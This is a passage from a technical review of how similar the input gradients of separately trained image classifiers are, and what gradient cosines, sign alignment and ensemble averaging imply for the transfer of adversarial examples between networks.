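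Rounding can still distort near-zero gradients. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_c$ rounds to exactly 1 once the wrong classes together have less than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the probability. The weight $p_c - 1$ then becomes 0 while the small $p_k$ of the wrong classes stay nonzero, so the computed gradient loses its $\nabla_x z_c$ term and points in the wrong direction. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens at about 0.0002, an ordinary level of confidence for an easy image. Code that avoids division by zero by replacing a tiny denominator with a constant such as 10⁻⁸ can add a second error, which pulls the cosine towards 0. Backpropagating from the logits with the weights $q_k$ and −1 avoids both errors, since those weights don't shrink as the network becomes more confident.

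With only two classes and a single output score, the choice of loss hardly matters. Demontis and colleagues used minus the label (+1 or −1) times the score, and any other loss that falls as the label times the score rises gives the same cosine. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) took gradients of the whole vector of output probabilities of a small digit classifier. Each probability has its own gradient, so a cosine also requires a rule for combining them. Adding them with equal weights, the simplest rule, doesn't work because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero.

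### Sign alignment

Most image attacks use an L∞ limit, for which the gradient cosine is no longer the surviving fraction of the white-box gain. The source's one-step perturbation is then $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S)$, and it raises the target's loss by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_S) \cdot g_T$. As Demontis and colleagues derive, an attacker with the target's own gradient would gain $\varepsilon \|g_T\|_1$, where $\|g_T\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g_T$. Sign alignment is the ratio of the two gains:

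$$\text{sign alignment} = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g_S) \cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|_1}$$

If the source and target models have gradients $g_S = (3, 1, 1, 1)$ and $g_T = (3, -1, -1, -1)$ on a four-pixel image, the dot product is 9 − 3 = 6 and both gradients have length √12, so the cosine is 0.5. A transferred L2 attack would achieve half the white-box gain. The transferred L∞ attack brightens every pixel by ε, which raises the target's loss by 3ε through the first pixel and lowers it by ε through each of the other three, so the net change is zero.

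| Measure | Value for these two gradients |
|---|---|
| Gradient cosine (surviving fraction, L2 limit) | 0.5 |
| Sign alignment (surviving fraction, L∞ limit) | 0 |
| Surviving fraction under an L1 limit | 1 |
| Cosine of the two sign vectors | −0.5 |
| Cosine of the absolute values | 1 |

An L1 limit caps the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The best attack then puts the whole change on the pixel with the largest gradient entry, which is the same pixel, with the same sign, in both networks. Jiang and Chen's "sign-alignment" is the cosine in the fourth row, which equals the share of pixels where the signs agree minus the share where they disagree. It doesn't depend on the size of the target's gradient entries, so it doesn't exactly measure the surviving fraction.

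These measures differ so much because one pixel accounts for three quarters of each gradient's squared length. If the gradients instead have many paired entries that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the cosine and the sign alignment are both about $\rho$. The cosine of the sign vectors is $(2/\pi) \arcsin \rho$, or about 0.64$\rho$ when $\rho$ is small. Gradients with a cosine of 0.04 would then have a sign alignment of 0.04 and a sign-vector cosine of 0.025, and their signs would agree at 51.3% of the pixels. A large gap between the cosine and the sign alignment of a real pair of networks therefore suggests that a few pixels dominate the cosine.

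Sign alignment also depends on which network is the source. If $g_T$ were (1, −1, −1, −1) instead, the sign alignment would be −0.5 from S to T and 0 from T to S, while the cosine would be 0 in both directions. A table of sign alignments therefore needs an entry for each ordered pair of networks, twice as many as a table of cosines.

### Saliency maps and absolute values

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. The simplest version is the absolute value of the input gradient. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde et al., 2023) describes a measure that takes the cosine between two networks' saliency maps for each class output, then averages over images and classes. The survey credits this measure to *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (Jones et al., 2022), which compared networks of different architectures. The measure needs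 no labels because it covers every class output.

Dropping the sign discards what an attacker most needs to know, which is whether to brighten or darken each pixel. The four-pixel gradients above have identical saliency maps and so score 1. Unrelated gradients also no longer score near 0, because the cosine of two lists of positive numbers is always positive. If the gradients have independent, normally distributed entries, the cosine of their absolute values is about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, in high dimensions. With the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution it would be 0.5. The measure also barely responds to weak agreement. Raising the correlation between normally distributed entries from 0 to 0.04 adds only about 0.0005 to the saliency-map cosine, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it only to 0.72. A saliency-map cosine of 0.6 between two trained networks is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline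 that uses the same absolute values.

Some papers instead take the absolute value after computing the cosine. This raises the null baseline far less, but it still doesn't distinguish a perturbation that would raise the target's loss from one that would lower it.

Rank correlation avoids the baseline of 0.64. Spearman's version ranks the pixels of each map by importance and correlates the ranks, so two maps that order the pixels independently score about 0. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) used it to compare maps from separately trained networks, both within one architecture (Inception-v3) and across two (Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121). Even the two Inception-v3 networks produced considerably different maps. Across architectures, the most similar maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer's coarse activations, and the least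 similar came from SmoothGrad and its variant, which average gradients over noisy copies of the input. A coarse map has few independent values, so the Grad-CAM result doesn't show that the pixel gradients agree. A shared bias towards the centre of the scan would also raise the rank correlation between any two maps.

### Averaging over images and networks

The average in step 6 gives every image the same weight, regardless of the size of its gradients. The alternative is a ratio of averages, which divides the average inner product by the square root of the product of the two average squared lengths. This gives more weight to images with large gradients. Suppose that at one image both gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2, and at a second, very confident image both have length 0.01 and a cosine of 0. The average cosine is 0.1, but the ratio of averages is about 0.2, because the second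 image adds almost nothing to the averages.

Jiang and Chen computed both kinds of average for the gradients of 15 networks at slightly noisy images. The average cosine was higher than the ratio for 14 of the networks, by 0.152 for ResNet-50 and by 0.008 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The kind of average may not explain the whole difference, because they compared a clean gradient with noisy ones for the average cosine, but noisy gradients with each other for the ratio.

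Woerl and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio, $r$, for many networks that differ only in their training randomness. It divides the length of the mean gradient at an image by the total standard deviation around that mean. It converts to a ratio of averages taken over pairs of networks:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[g \cdot g']}{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2} = \frac{r^2}{1 + r^2}$$

For example, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.2. This conversion makes the signal-to-noise measurements comparable with ordinary gradient cosines, provided that both use the same objective.

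Averaging the gradients before taking the cosine changes the result far more. Wang and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of five widths, scaled their gradients to length 1, averaged them within each width, and compared the averages. The resulting cosines within an architecture were close to 1, although individual networks agreed much less. Let $\rho$ be the expected cosine between any two individual networks, whether or not they are in the same group. The mean of $n$ such unit vectors has a squared length of about $(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$, and the inner product of two group means is about $\rho$. Their cosine is therefore about

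$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.04, the cosine between the average gradients of two groups would be 0.29 for groups of 10 networks and 0.81 for groups of 100, because averaging largely cancels the parts specific to each network and leaves the shared part. The high cosines that Wang and colleagues report are therefore good evidence that networks of different widths share a mean gradient direction, but they are little help in predicting whether an attack made on one network would work on another. That prediction requires the average of the pairwise cosines, which Wang and colleagues also report.

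Step 7 includes two intervals because the error from the choice of images can be small while the error from the choice of networks is large. For the first interval, a bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of images with replacement from the original set, recomputes the average and takes the middle 95% of the results. For the second, it redraws the networks. Redrawing the pairs as if independent would make the interval too narrow, because five networks give ten pairs and each network appears in four of them. The ten cosines of Liu and colleagues average 0.021. Leaving out GoogLeNet raises the average to 0.027, and leaving out ResNet-152 or ResNet-101 lowers it to 0.018, so the result depends noticeably on which networks were available to download.

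Jiang and Chen show the same difference for attack success rates. They measured how random resizing affects attacks from one source. Resampling images gave an interval 3.9 percentage points wide for one target and 5.1 for another, while resampling the targets gave an interval 9.7 points wide for the average over all four. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compute one similarity value for each pair of networks, study the distribution of these values, and estimate p-values with a permutation test. This treats the pair as the unit of evidence, but pairs that share a network are not independent.

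One pair can be enough to estimate the similarity, at least for small networks. Wang and colleagues found that the cosine between two single networks, averaged over the test set, was close to the average over 100 networks of each width on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Clean point or attack path

The procedure above measures both gradients at the clean image. For an attack with many steps, one can instead measure them at each modified image along the source's attack path, as *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* does. The result then depends on the attack's step size and number of steps, and it changes when the networks swap roles, because each source produces its own path. The runner-up classes also affect the similarity differently along the path. As the attack moves the source's probability into one wrong class, the source's gradient comes to depend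 mainly on that class, while the target may still give most of its remaining probability to another. Jiang and Chen tested in 2026 which of the two measurements is more informative about transfer.

A third option is to compare the finished perturbation with the target's clean gradient, which *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) seems to do. The average alignment there was 0.398 from an ordinary neural network to a quantum-circuit classifier and 0.364 in the other direction, whereas a plain gradient cosine is the same both ways. Random displacements of the same length had an alignment of about 0, and perturbations tested on the network that produced them had 0.712 and 0.554. A plain gradient cosine would be 1 in that last case, so 0.398 is best judged against a ceiling of 0.55 to 0.71. Even a one-step L∞ perturbation has a cosine of only about 0.8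 with the gradient that produced it, if the gradient's entries are normally distributed.

### Other gradient-based measures

In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues separate measures of representational similarity, which compare networks' internal activations, from measures of functional similarity, which compare their outputs. They place gradient-based measures in the second group, assuming that similar networks have similar gradients. The gradient-based measures include the saliency-map cosine and two others that use gradients only indirectly, through adversarial examples.

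| Measure | What it compares | Labels needed | Same value if the networks swap roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Gradients of the loss | Yes | Yes |
| Saliency-map cosine | Absolute gradients of every class output | No | Yes |
| ModelDiff | How far adversarial examples shift each network's outputs | Yes | No |
| Adversarial transferability | Errors on each other's adversarial examples | Yes | Yes |

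ModelDiff makes adversarial examples on one network and runs both networks on them. For each image and each network, it takes the cosine between the output probabilities before and after the attack. This gives one list of numbers per network, and the score is the cosine between the two lists. All the numbers are positive, so unrelated networks can score well above zero too.

The adversarial transferability measure uses images that both networks classify correctly. Adversarial examples made on each network are tested on the other, and the score is the logarithm of the average of the two error percentages. Complete transfer scores log(100), or 4.6, and 10% transfer scores 2.3, so half the maximum score corresponds to a tenth of the maximum transfer rate. This measure and ModelDiff both depend on the attack's final effect, so they also reflect factors that the gradient cosine leaves out, such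 as the size of the target's gradients.

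## How similar are the gradients of networks that differ in seed, architecture or training data?

Measured gradient cosines range from about 0.01 between ImageNet classifiers to almost 0.9 between simple classifiers of handwritten digits. Few studies vary the seed, training data or architecture one at a time, so comparing two published values rarely isolates the effect of any of them. The values are easier to interpret if we split each gradient into a part that every training run would produce and a part specific to one run.

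### The shared part of a gradient

Fix a recipe, meaning an architecture, a source of training data and the training settings. The seed remains random, and perhaps the sample of training images does too. At a given image, scale each network's gradient to length 1 and let $s$ be the average of these vectors over all the runs that the recipe could produce. The gradient of one run is then

$$u = s + r$$

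where $r$ is specific to that run and averages to zero over runs. For two independent runs, the terms involving $r$ and $r'$ vanish on average, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot u'] = \|s\|^2 = \rho$$

The expected cosine $\rho$ is therefore the share of each gradient's squared length that the runs have in common.

The true average cosine between runs of one recipe is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The average of −0.08 for the small convolutional networks in *FlyHack* is therefore probably due to chance.

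Varying more things between runs can't raise $\rho$ on average. Suppose one group of runs varies only the seed, and another varies both the seed and the training images. Seed-only runs on each training set share a vector, and $s$ for the second group is the average of these vectors over training sets. The squared length of an average is never more than the average squared length, so the cosine when both vary can't exceed the average seed-only cosine.

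For two different recipes, $a$ and $b$, the expected cosine is $\rho_{ab} = s_a \cdot s_b$. Dividing it by the lengths of the two shared parts gives the cosine between the shared parts alone:

$$\cos(s_a, s_b) = \frac{\rho_{ab}}{\sqrt{\rho_{aa}\,\rho_{bb}}}$$

Psychologists use the same correction for correlations between unreliable tests. Here it helps distinguish two possible reasons for a low cosine between recipes: their networks may have learned to respond to different things, or they may respond to the same things with a lot of run-specific variation. The correction requires $\rho_{aa}$ and $\rho_{bb}$, the cosines between separate runs of each recipe, which we can get from the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues.

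### Different training data

The support vector machines (SVMs) in the earlier example come from a larger experiment of 2019, in which Demontis and colleagues trained five types of classifier to tell 8s from 9s, each in a weakly and a strongly regularised version:

- linear SVMs
- SVMs with a nonlinear (RBF) kernel
- logistic regression
- ridge classifiers, which fit the labels by least squares
- fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, with and without weight decay

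The source and the target again had separate sets of 5,900 training images. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times with new splits of the data and averaged the cosines over unmodified test digits of 784 pixels. These are the cosines for three of the five types:

| Source ↓ / Target → | SVM, weak | SVM, strong | Ridge, weak | Ridge, strong | Network, no decay | Network, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
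| SVM, weak | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| SVM, strong | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Ridge, weak | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Ridge, strong | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Network, no decay | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Network, decay | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The diagonal entries are below 1 because they compare two models trained on different images. The table is slightly asymmetric, although cosine similarity is symmetric. The two entries for the pair of a weak and a strong SVM, 0.35 and 0.32, come from different sets of trained models, so differences of 0.03 elsewhere in the table may be noise.

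Strong regularisation raised the diagonal entry for all five types, including logistic regression (from 0.25 to 0.51) and the RBF SVMs (from 0.67 to 0.87). The effect was largest for linear SVMs. Training a linear SVM is a convex problem, so the same images give the same solution whatever the seed, and two linear SVMs differ only because of the images they were trained on. The training sample accounts for 86% of the squared length of the gradient with weak regularisation and 12% with strong regularisation. The test errors are 3% and 2%, so two accurate models don't necessarily have similar gradients.

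If the gradients pointed in uniformly random directions in 784 dimensions, the average of ten cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.011, and 0.14 would be about 12 standard deviations above the chance value of zero. Only the ten repetitions reduce the noise, because the gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, with a sign that depends on the label, so every test image gives the same cosine. The effective dimension of digit gradients is certainly below 784, but it would have to be below about 20 to bring 0.14 within two standard deviations of zero. This calculation treats the repetitions as independent, which overstates the evidence because they all draw on the same pool of digits.

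We can now apply the correction from the previous subsection, using the average of the two entries for each pair:

| Pair | Measured cosine | Cosine between the shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak SVM and strong SVM | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Strong SVM and network with decay | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Weak SVM and network with decay | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Weak ridge and strong SVM | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Strong ridge and network with decay | 0.45 | 0.73 |

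The weakly regularised SVM has low cosines with the other models in the first table because of the variation that each training sample adds. Its shared direction is nearly the same as that of the strongly regularised SVM and the neural network. The ridge classifiers have a different shared direction, perhaps because least squares also penalises scores that are too far on the correct side, while the SVM's loss does not. On this task, the choice between a linear model and a small neural network mattered less than the regularisation and the training loss.

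On digits, the networks' gradients also mostly share a single direction across images, roughly the change that makes an 8 look like a 9. A linear SVM has one gradient for every 8 and its exact reverse for every 9. The networks with weight decay have an average cosine of 0.80 with the strong SVMs, which implies a cosine of about 0.85 with the SVMs' shared direction (0.80 divided by √0.88). If the rest of their gradients were unrelated, two such networks would have a cosine of about 0.73 even at two different 8s, compared with 0.80 at the same image. An ImageNet classifier has a thousand classes and no single direction of this kind, which is one reason not to expect cosines of 0.65 to 0.80 there.

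Demontis and colleagues also trained the source models on a fifth of the data, which is 1,180 images. They report the effect on transfer rather than on the cosine, but the targets were the same, so a change in transfer mostly reflects a change in the source's alignment with them. With perturbations of L2 length 2, the average error over twelve targets was:

| Source | 1,180 training images | 5,900 training images |
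|---|---|---|
| Network, no decay | 55% | 56% |
| Network, decay | 58% | 66% |
| SVM, strong | 64% | 69% |
| SVM, weak | 41% | 22% |

A larger training set does not by itself make independently trained models agree. Five times as much data helped the first three sources only a little and made the weakly regularised SVM much worse. Weakly regularised logistic regression also got worse, falling from 51% to 31%. One possible explanation is that a linear model can fit 1,180 images with modest weights, but fitting the awkward cases among 5,900 takes large weights on pixels that matter for only a few digits.

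### Different seeds

The neural networks in the digit experiments differed in both seed and training images. Varying the images as well as the seed can only lower the average cosine, so networks trained on the same images with different seeds should have average cosines of at least about 0.65 without weight decay and 0.80 with it. A similar argument gives a rough lower bound for ImageNet. The average cosine between two architectures can't exceed the mean of their two seed-only cosines, because $2\,s_a \cdot s_b \le \|s_a\|^2 + \|s_b\|^2$, where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are each architecture's unit-length gradients averaged over seeds. Liu and colleagues found cosines of 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets of different depths, so two ResNets of the same depth should have a cosine at least that high on average. This bound assumes that the few networks they downloaded were typical runs.

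Studies of gradient diversity more directly compare networks that differ only in seed. These studies try to defend an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined, by training its members to have dissimilar gradients. The undefended control is a group of ordinary networks that share an architecture and a training set and differ only in training randomness. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, used groups of five networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they recorded the largest of the ten pairwise gradient cosines, which they call the coherence of the group.

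Coherence is expected to be higher by chance than the average cosine because it is the largest of the ten pairwise cosines among five networks. For unrelated gradients, this maximum averages about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input values, that is 0.03 if the gradient directions are uniformly random and 0.15 if their effective dimension is 100. A coherence of 0.1 among five CIFAR-10 networks could therefore occur by chance, while an average cosine of 0.1 over many images and pairs would be much harder to explain that way.

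Kariyappa and Qureshi then trained a second group with a penalty on a smooth approximation of the coherence:

$$\text{GAL} = \log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(g_a, g_b)\big)$$

One proposed ideal for two networks is a cosine of −1, since any small input change that raises one loss would then lower the other. With five networks, the average pairwise cosine can't fall below −0.25, because the sum of their five normalized gradients has a squared length of 5 plus 20 times that average, which can't be negative.

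The attacker in their experiments used another ensemble of five separately trained networks with the same architecture and training data. Here are the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with at most 0.03 of change per pixel:

| Target ensemble | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under an iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.9% | 28.8% | 8.6% |
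| Trained with the penalty | 84.0% | 58.4% | 67.7% |

For the ordinary ensemble, different seeds offered almost no protection. The penalised ensemble was far harder to fool, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about five points lower. On MNIST, the drop was 0.2 points. Networks can therefore classify well without much of the agreement between seeds that ordinary training produces. The larger drop on CIFAR-10 suggests that some of this agreement comes from features that are useful for the task, although a penalty can also reduce accuracy simply by making training harder.

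These controls may not represent standard networks, because Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced the usual ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs, with leaky ReLUs. They found that ReLUs left many zeros in the input gradient and stalled the training of the penalty. Zeros also lower the cosine. If each of two gradients were zero at an independently chosen random half of the pixels, their cosine would be about half what it would be without the zeros. The gradients of two leaky-ReLU networks may therefore be more similar than those of two ReLU networks.

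*Guardian of the Ensembles* (2021) used groups of three ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its penalty applies to the gradients of hidden-layer outputs with respect to the input, in the first seven convolutional layers. An iterative attack computed on three other ResNet-20s, which changed each pixel by at most 0.07, reduced the undefended group's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 1.6%. With the penalty, accuracy under the attack was 15.7%. To check that the penalty had made the networks more diverse, the study used linear CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, to compare their activations, and found that undefended networks were similar at every layer.

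The study treats a high CKA as a sign that two networks have similar decision boundaries, but CKA depends only on the activations at the images in the comparison. Two networks could have identical activations at all of these images and still respond differently to a small change in a pixel, because the values of a function at separate points don't determine its derivatives. High CKA between seeds therefore doesn't establish a high gradient cosine.

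### Different architectures

The gradients of two ResNets share a component common to all image classifiers and another common only to ResNets. In Liu and colleagues' table, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two ResNets was about twice that between the gradients of a ResNet and the other two networks. So about half of what two ResNets share is specific to ResNets, though this estimate is rough because the table rounds to two decimals.

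Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, used a more varied group of six source models. Four were ordinary ResNets, and the other two, a ResNet-50 and a transformer, were trained on adversarial examples. They tested attacks on 31 held-out models, from AlexNet to recent transformers, using 1,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels. They report average gradient cosines under two attacks, MI (a standard iterative attack with momentum) and MI-CWA (their own method).

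| Pairs of models | MI | MI-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Source with source | 0.185 | 0.193 |
| Source with held-out | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| Held-out with held-out | 0.061 | 0.076 |

The cosines depend on the attack, so the gradients must have been computed on images that the attack had modified. The cosines are therefore not directly comparable with those that Liu and colleagues measured on clean images.

I think an artefact of averaging explains why, in the first row, the source models' average cosine with each other is eight times their average cosine with held-out models. If the average over all 36 combinations of the six source models includes each model's cosine of 1 with itself, those six ones contribute 6/36, or 0.167, and the other 30 combinations average only about 0.022. The same correction gives 0.032 for MI-CWA. These values are almost identical to the 0.024 and 0.032 between source and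 held-out models. It is hard to believe that the average excludes self-comparisons. It would then cover 15 pairs, and even if the two adversarially trained models had a cosine of 1 with each other, the other 14 pairs would have to average 0.127, more than three times the highest cosine that Liu and colleagues found between ResNets.

With 31 held-out models, one in 31 of the combinations is a self-comparison. Removing these also lowers the 0.061 in the last row, to about 0.030. All three kinds of pair would then have cosines between 0.02 and 0.03 under the standard attack.

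These averages are well above chance, even if the effective dimension is low. In the earlier example, with an effective dimension of 1,000 and some correlation between images, the standard error for one pair of networks was about 0.01. Pairing six source models with 31 held-out models gives 186 pairs. Chance alignments are unrelated from pair to pair, so they largely cancel in the average, and its standard error falls below 0.001.

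A more serious doubt is whether all the pairs were trained independently. Seven of the 31 held-out models are defences that filter or otherwise modify the input before classifying it, and six of these contain a ResNet-50, which is also one of the source models. If a defence uses the same trained weights as the source, the two were not trained independently and their gradients could be very similar. Six such pairs with a cosine of 0.5 would contribute 0.016 to the average of 0.024, and all the other pairs would contribute only 0.008. I would therefore treat 0.024 as an upper estimate for networks that share no weights.

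The difference between the two columns shows that the cosine also depends on the image at which we measure it. MI-CWA looks for modified images at which the source models' gradients agree. It takes a small step along the first model's gradient, then a step along the second model's gradient at the new point, and so on through the group. The second model's gradient at the new point differs from its gradient at the starting point by a term that depends on the direction of the first step. Chen and colleagues show that, for small steps, this term raises the cosine between the models' gradients when averaged over the order of the models. The method also raised the cosine with held-out models, which the attack had not used, from 0.024 to 0.032.

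The table doesn't separate convolutional networks from transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and relate the patches to each other through attention. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, compare the two families by transfer rate. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with at most 8/255 of change per pixel. Averaging their results for the standard momentum attack over the targets in each family gives:

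| Source model | Success on five other transformers | Success on four convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 48% | 26% |
| DeiT-B | 73% | 35% |
| CaiT-S/24 | 55% | 27% |
| Visformer-S | 26% | 28% |

Adversarial examples from the first three sources are about twice as successful against transformers as against convolutional networks. This could mean that transformers have gradients more similar to each other's, or that these particular convolutional networks were harder to fool. The last row favours the first explanation. Adversarial examples from Visformer, a transformer that includes convolutions, did equally well against both families, so the convolutional targets were not harder to fool in general. The evidence is indirect, because a transfer rate also depends on the size of the target's gradients, and all four sources are transformers.

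Gao and colleagues also propose that the shared part of transformers' gradients comes from low and middle spatial frequencies, which carry shapes and broad structure. They argue that transformers trained on the same dataset rely on similar frequencies in this range but respond differently to fine detail. Their attack therefore amplifies these frequencies in the image before computing the gradient. It also weakens gradient signals inside the network that they attribute to the source model alone.

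| Attack | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 47% | 30% |
| Weakening model-specific signals | 62% | 46% |
| Amplifying low and middle frequencies | 73% | 56% |
| Both steps | 78% | 64% |

The gains are as large on convolutional networks as on transformers, so what the two steps bring out is probably not specific to transformers. It's less clear that the frequencies cause the gains, because the amplification step also adds random noise to the image and applies a mask taken from an earlier attack. Both vary the input in ways that could improve transfer by themselves.

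### Combining the gradients of several networks

The shared part also determines how well an average over several source models can match an unseen target. Take $M$ source models, scale their gradients to length 1, and average them. As with the averaged gradients of Wang and colleagues, the average has a squared length of about $(1 + (M-1)\rho)/M$, and its inner product with the target's unit gradient is still about $\rho$. The expected cosine between the target and the average is therefore about

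$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1 + (M-1)\rho)/M}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}}$$

| Number of source models | $\rho$ = 0.02 | $\rho$ = 0.04 | $\rho$ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| No limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

When the pairwise cosine $\rho$ is 0.04, using ten source models instead of one nearly triples the cosine with the target, but no number of sources can raise it above 0.2. The limit is $\sqrt{\rho}$, because part of the target's gradient is specific to it and can't be predicted from other networks. Ensembles help most when the pairwise cosine is low. For the digit networks without weight decay (last column), even an unlimited number of sources would raise the cosine only from 0.65 to 0.81.

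This arithmetic assumes that every source gradient has the same length. Attacks that average the losses without rescaling give more weight to models with larger gradients. If the pairwise cosines are small and one of ten models has a gradient ten times as long as each of the others, the ensemble does only about as well as 3.3 equally weighted models.

The source models may also be more similar to each other than to the target. Let $\rho_w$ be the average cosine among the sources and $\rho_t$ the average cosine between a source and the target. The expected cosine between the target and the average becomes

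$$\rho_t\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho_w}}$$

If each source gradient has a cosine $\rho_t$ of 0.02 with the target gradient, the average of ten source gradients has a cosine of 0.054 with the target when the sources have a cosine of 0.04 with one another, but only 0.027 when they have a cosine of 0.5 with one another. With the corrected values from Chen and colleagues (0.022 between sources and 0.024 with the target), the average of six source gradients would have a cosine of 0.056 with the target.

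The input gradient of a weakly regularised SVM has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with that of a neural network trained with weight decay, and 0.14 with that of another weakly regularised SVM. The average gradient of ten such SVMs, each trained on its own sample of images, should have a cosine of about 0.65 with the neural network's gradient, and an average over very many of them about 0.83. These last two values are predictions from the formula, not measurements, because training the SVMs on disjoint samples would take far more digits than MNIST has.

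Liu and colleagues claimed that the gradient of an ensemble is almost orthogonal to the gradient of each of its members. If $M$ members have gradients of equal length and pairwise cosine $\rho$, each member's cosine with the ensemble is $\sqrt{(1 + (M-1)\rho)/M}$. For four members, this is 0.5 if their gradients are orthogonal and 0.51 if their pairwise cosine is 0.02. Both values correspond to an angle of about 60 degrees, which is far from orthogonal, especially in 150,528 dimensions.

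The claim also fails when the members' gradients differ in size. If an ensemble averages its members' losses, or their probabilities for the correct class, its gradient is a sum of the members' gradients with positive weights. If those gradients are orthogonal, their squared cosines with the ensemble's gradient add up to 1. The average cosine for four members then lies between 0.25, when one member dominates completely, and 0.5, when all four contribute equally. It could be close to zero only if the members' gradients opposed each other and cancelled. That can happen at the end of a long attack, when no small change raises the combined loss any further, but the cosines that Liu and colleagues measured on clean images were all positive.

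The claim does hold for a network outside the ensemble. When pairwise cosines are 0.02 to 0.04, the average gradient of four source models has a cosine of 0.04 to 0.08 with the gradient of a fifth network, an angle of more than 85 degrees.

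## How does gradient agreement change from layer to layer and during training?

The cosines so far compare gradients at the pixels, almost always for fully trained networks. Backpropagation passes through every hidden layer before it reaches the pixels, so we can also ask at which layer two networks start to differ. Let $h$ be the list of a layer's activations, and let the hidden gradient $g_h$ be the derivatives of the loss with respect to those activations. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

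$$g_x = J^\top g_h$$

where $J$ holds the derivative of each activation with respect to each pixel. Two networks can disagree at the pixels because they compute different activations from the image, which changes $J$, or because their later layers use similar activations differently, which changes $g_h$. Comparing hidden gradients would separate these two causes, but it is harder than comparing input gradients.

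### Why hidden gradients can't be compared directly

Input gradients can be compared pixel by pixel because both networks receive the same pixels, but a hidden unit's position in its layer has no fixed meaning. Swapping two units of a layer, together with all their weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. For example, if the hidden gradient of a three-unit layer is (2, −1, 2), swapping the first two units changes it to (−1, 2, 2). The cosine between these two hidden gradients is 0, although the networks compute the same function and their input gradients have a cosine of 1.

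Other changes to a network can also alter its hidden gradients without altering its outputs. In a ReLU network, we can multiply the weights and bias feeding one unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, which makes that unit's entry in the hidden gradient ten times smaller. We can also rotate a layer's activations if the next layer's weights undo the rotation. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups of such transformations in their survey, from permutations up to any invertible linear map plus a shift.

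Training doesn't put the units in a standard order either. All units in a fully connected layer start with weights from the same distribution and are trained by the same rule, so every ordering is equally likely. The shared part of the hidden gradient, $s$ in the earlier decomposition, therefore has the same value at every unit. A raw cosine between two such layers can reflect only the average entry of the gradients, however similar the networks are. Layers also differ in width, and the cosine is undefined for lists of different lengths.

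### Mapping one network's activations onto the other's

One way around the problem is to learn how the units of the two networks correspond:

1. Run the source and the target on many images and record their activations, $a$ and $b$, at the chosen layers.
2. Fit a matrix $M$ so that $Ma$ predicts $b$ as well as possible.
3. Compute the hidden gradients $g_a$ and $g_b$ on new images.
4. Convert the target's gradient into the source's coordinates as $M^\top g_b$, and take its cosine with $g_a$.

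Step 4 is easy to get wrong because, by the chain rule, gradients convert differently from activations. If a target unit's activation is ten times that of the matching source unit, we convert to the source unit's scale by dividing the activation by 10 but multiplying the gradient by 10. Dividing the gradient by 10 instead would make that entry 100 times too small.

The result depends on the quality of the map. If a layer has more units than there are images, many matrices fit the activations perfectly but differ in how they map directions along which the recorded activations don't vary. An adversarial perturbation may push the activations in those directions. The cosine also depends on the scale of the source network's units, so it can change when the networks swap roles. Chance agreement is larger than at the pixels. The VGG-19 spectra imply that the cosine between unrelated gradients has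 a standard deviation of at least 0.09 to 0.16, before counting any agreement that fitting the map could produce by itself.

I know of no published gradient cosine computed this way. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) used activations to search for groups of neurons in two networks that represent the same thing, and found only a few simple matches of small size.

### Centred kernel alignment

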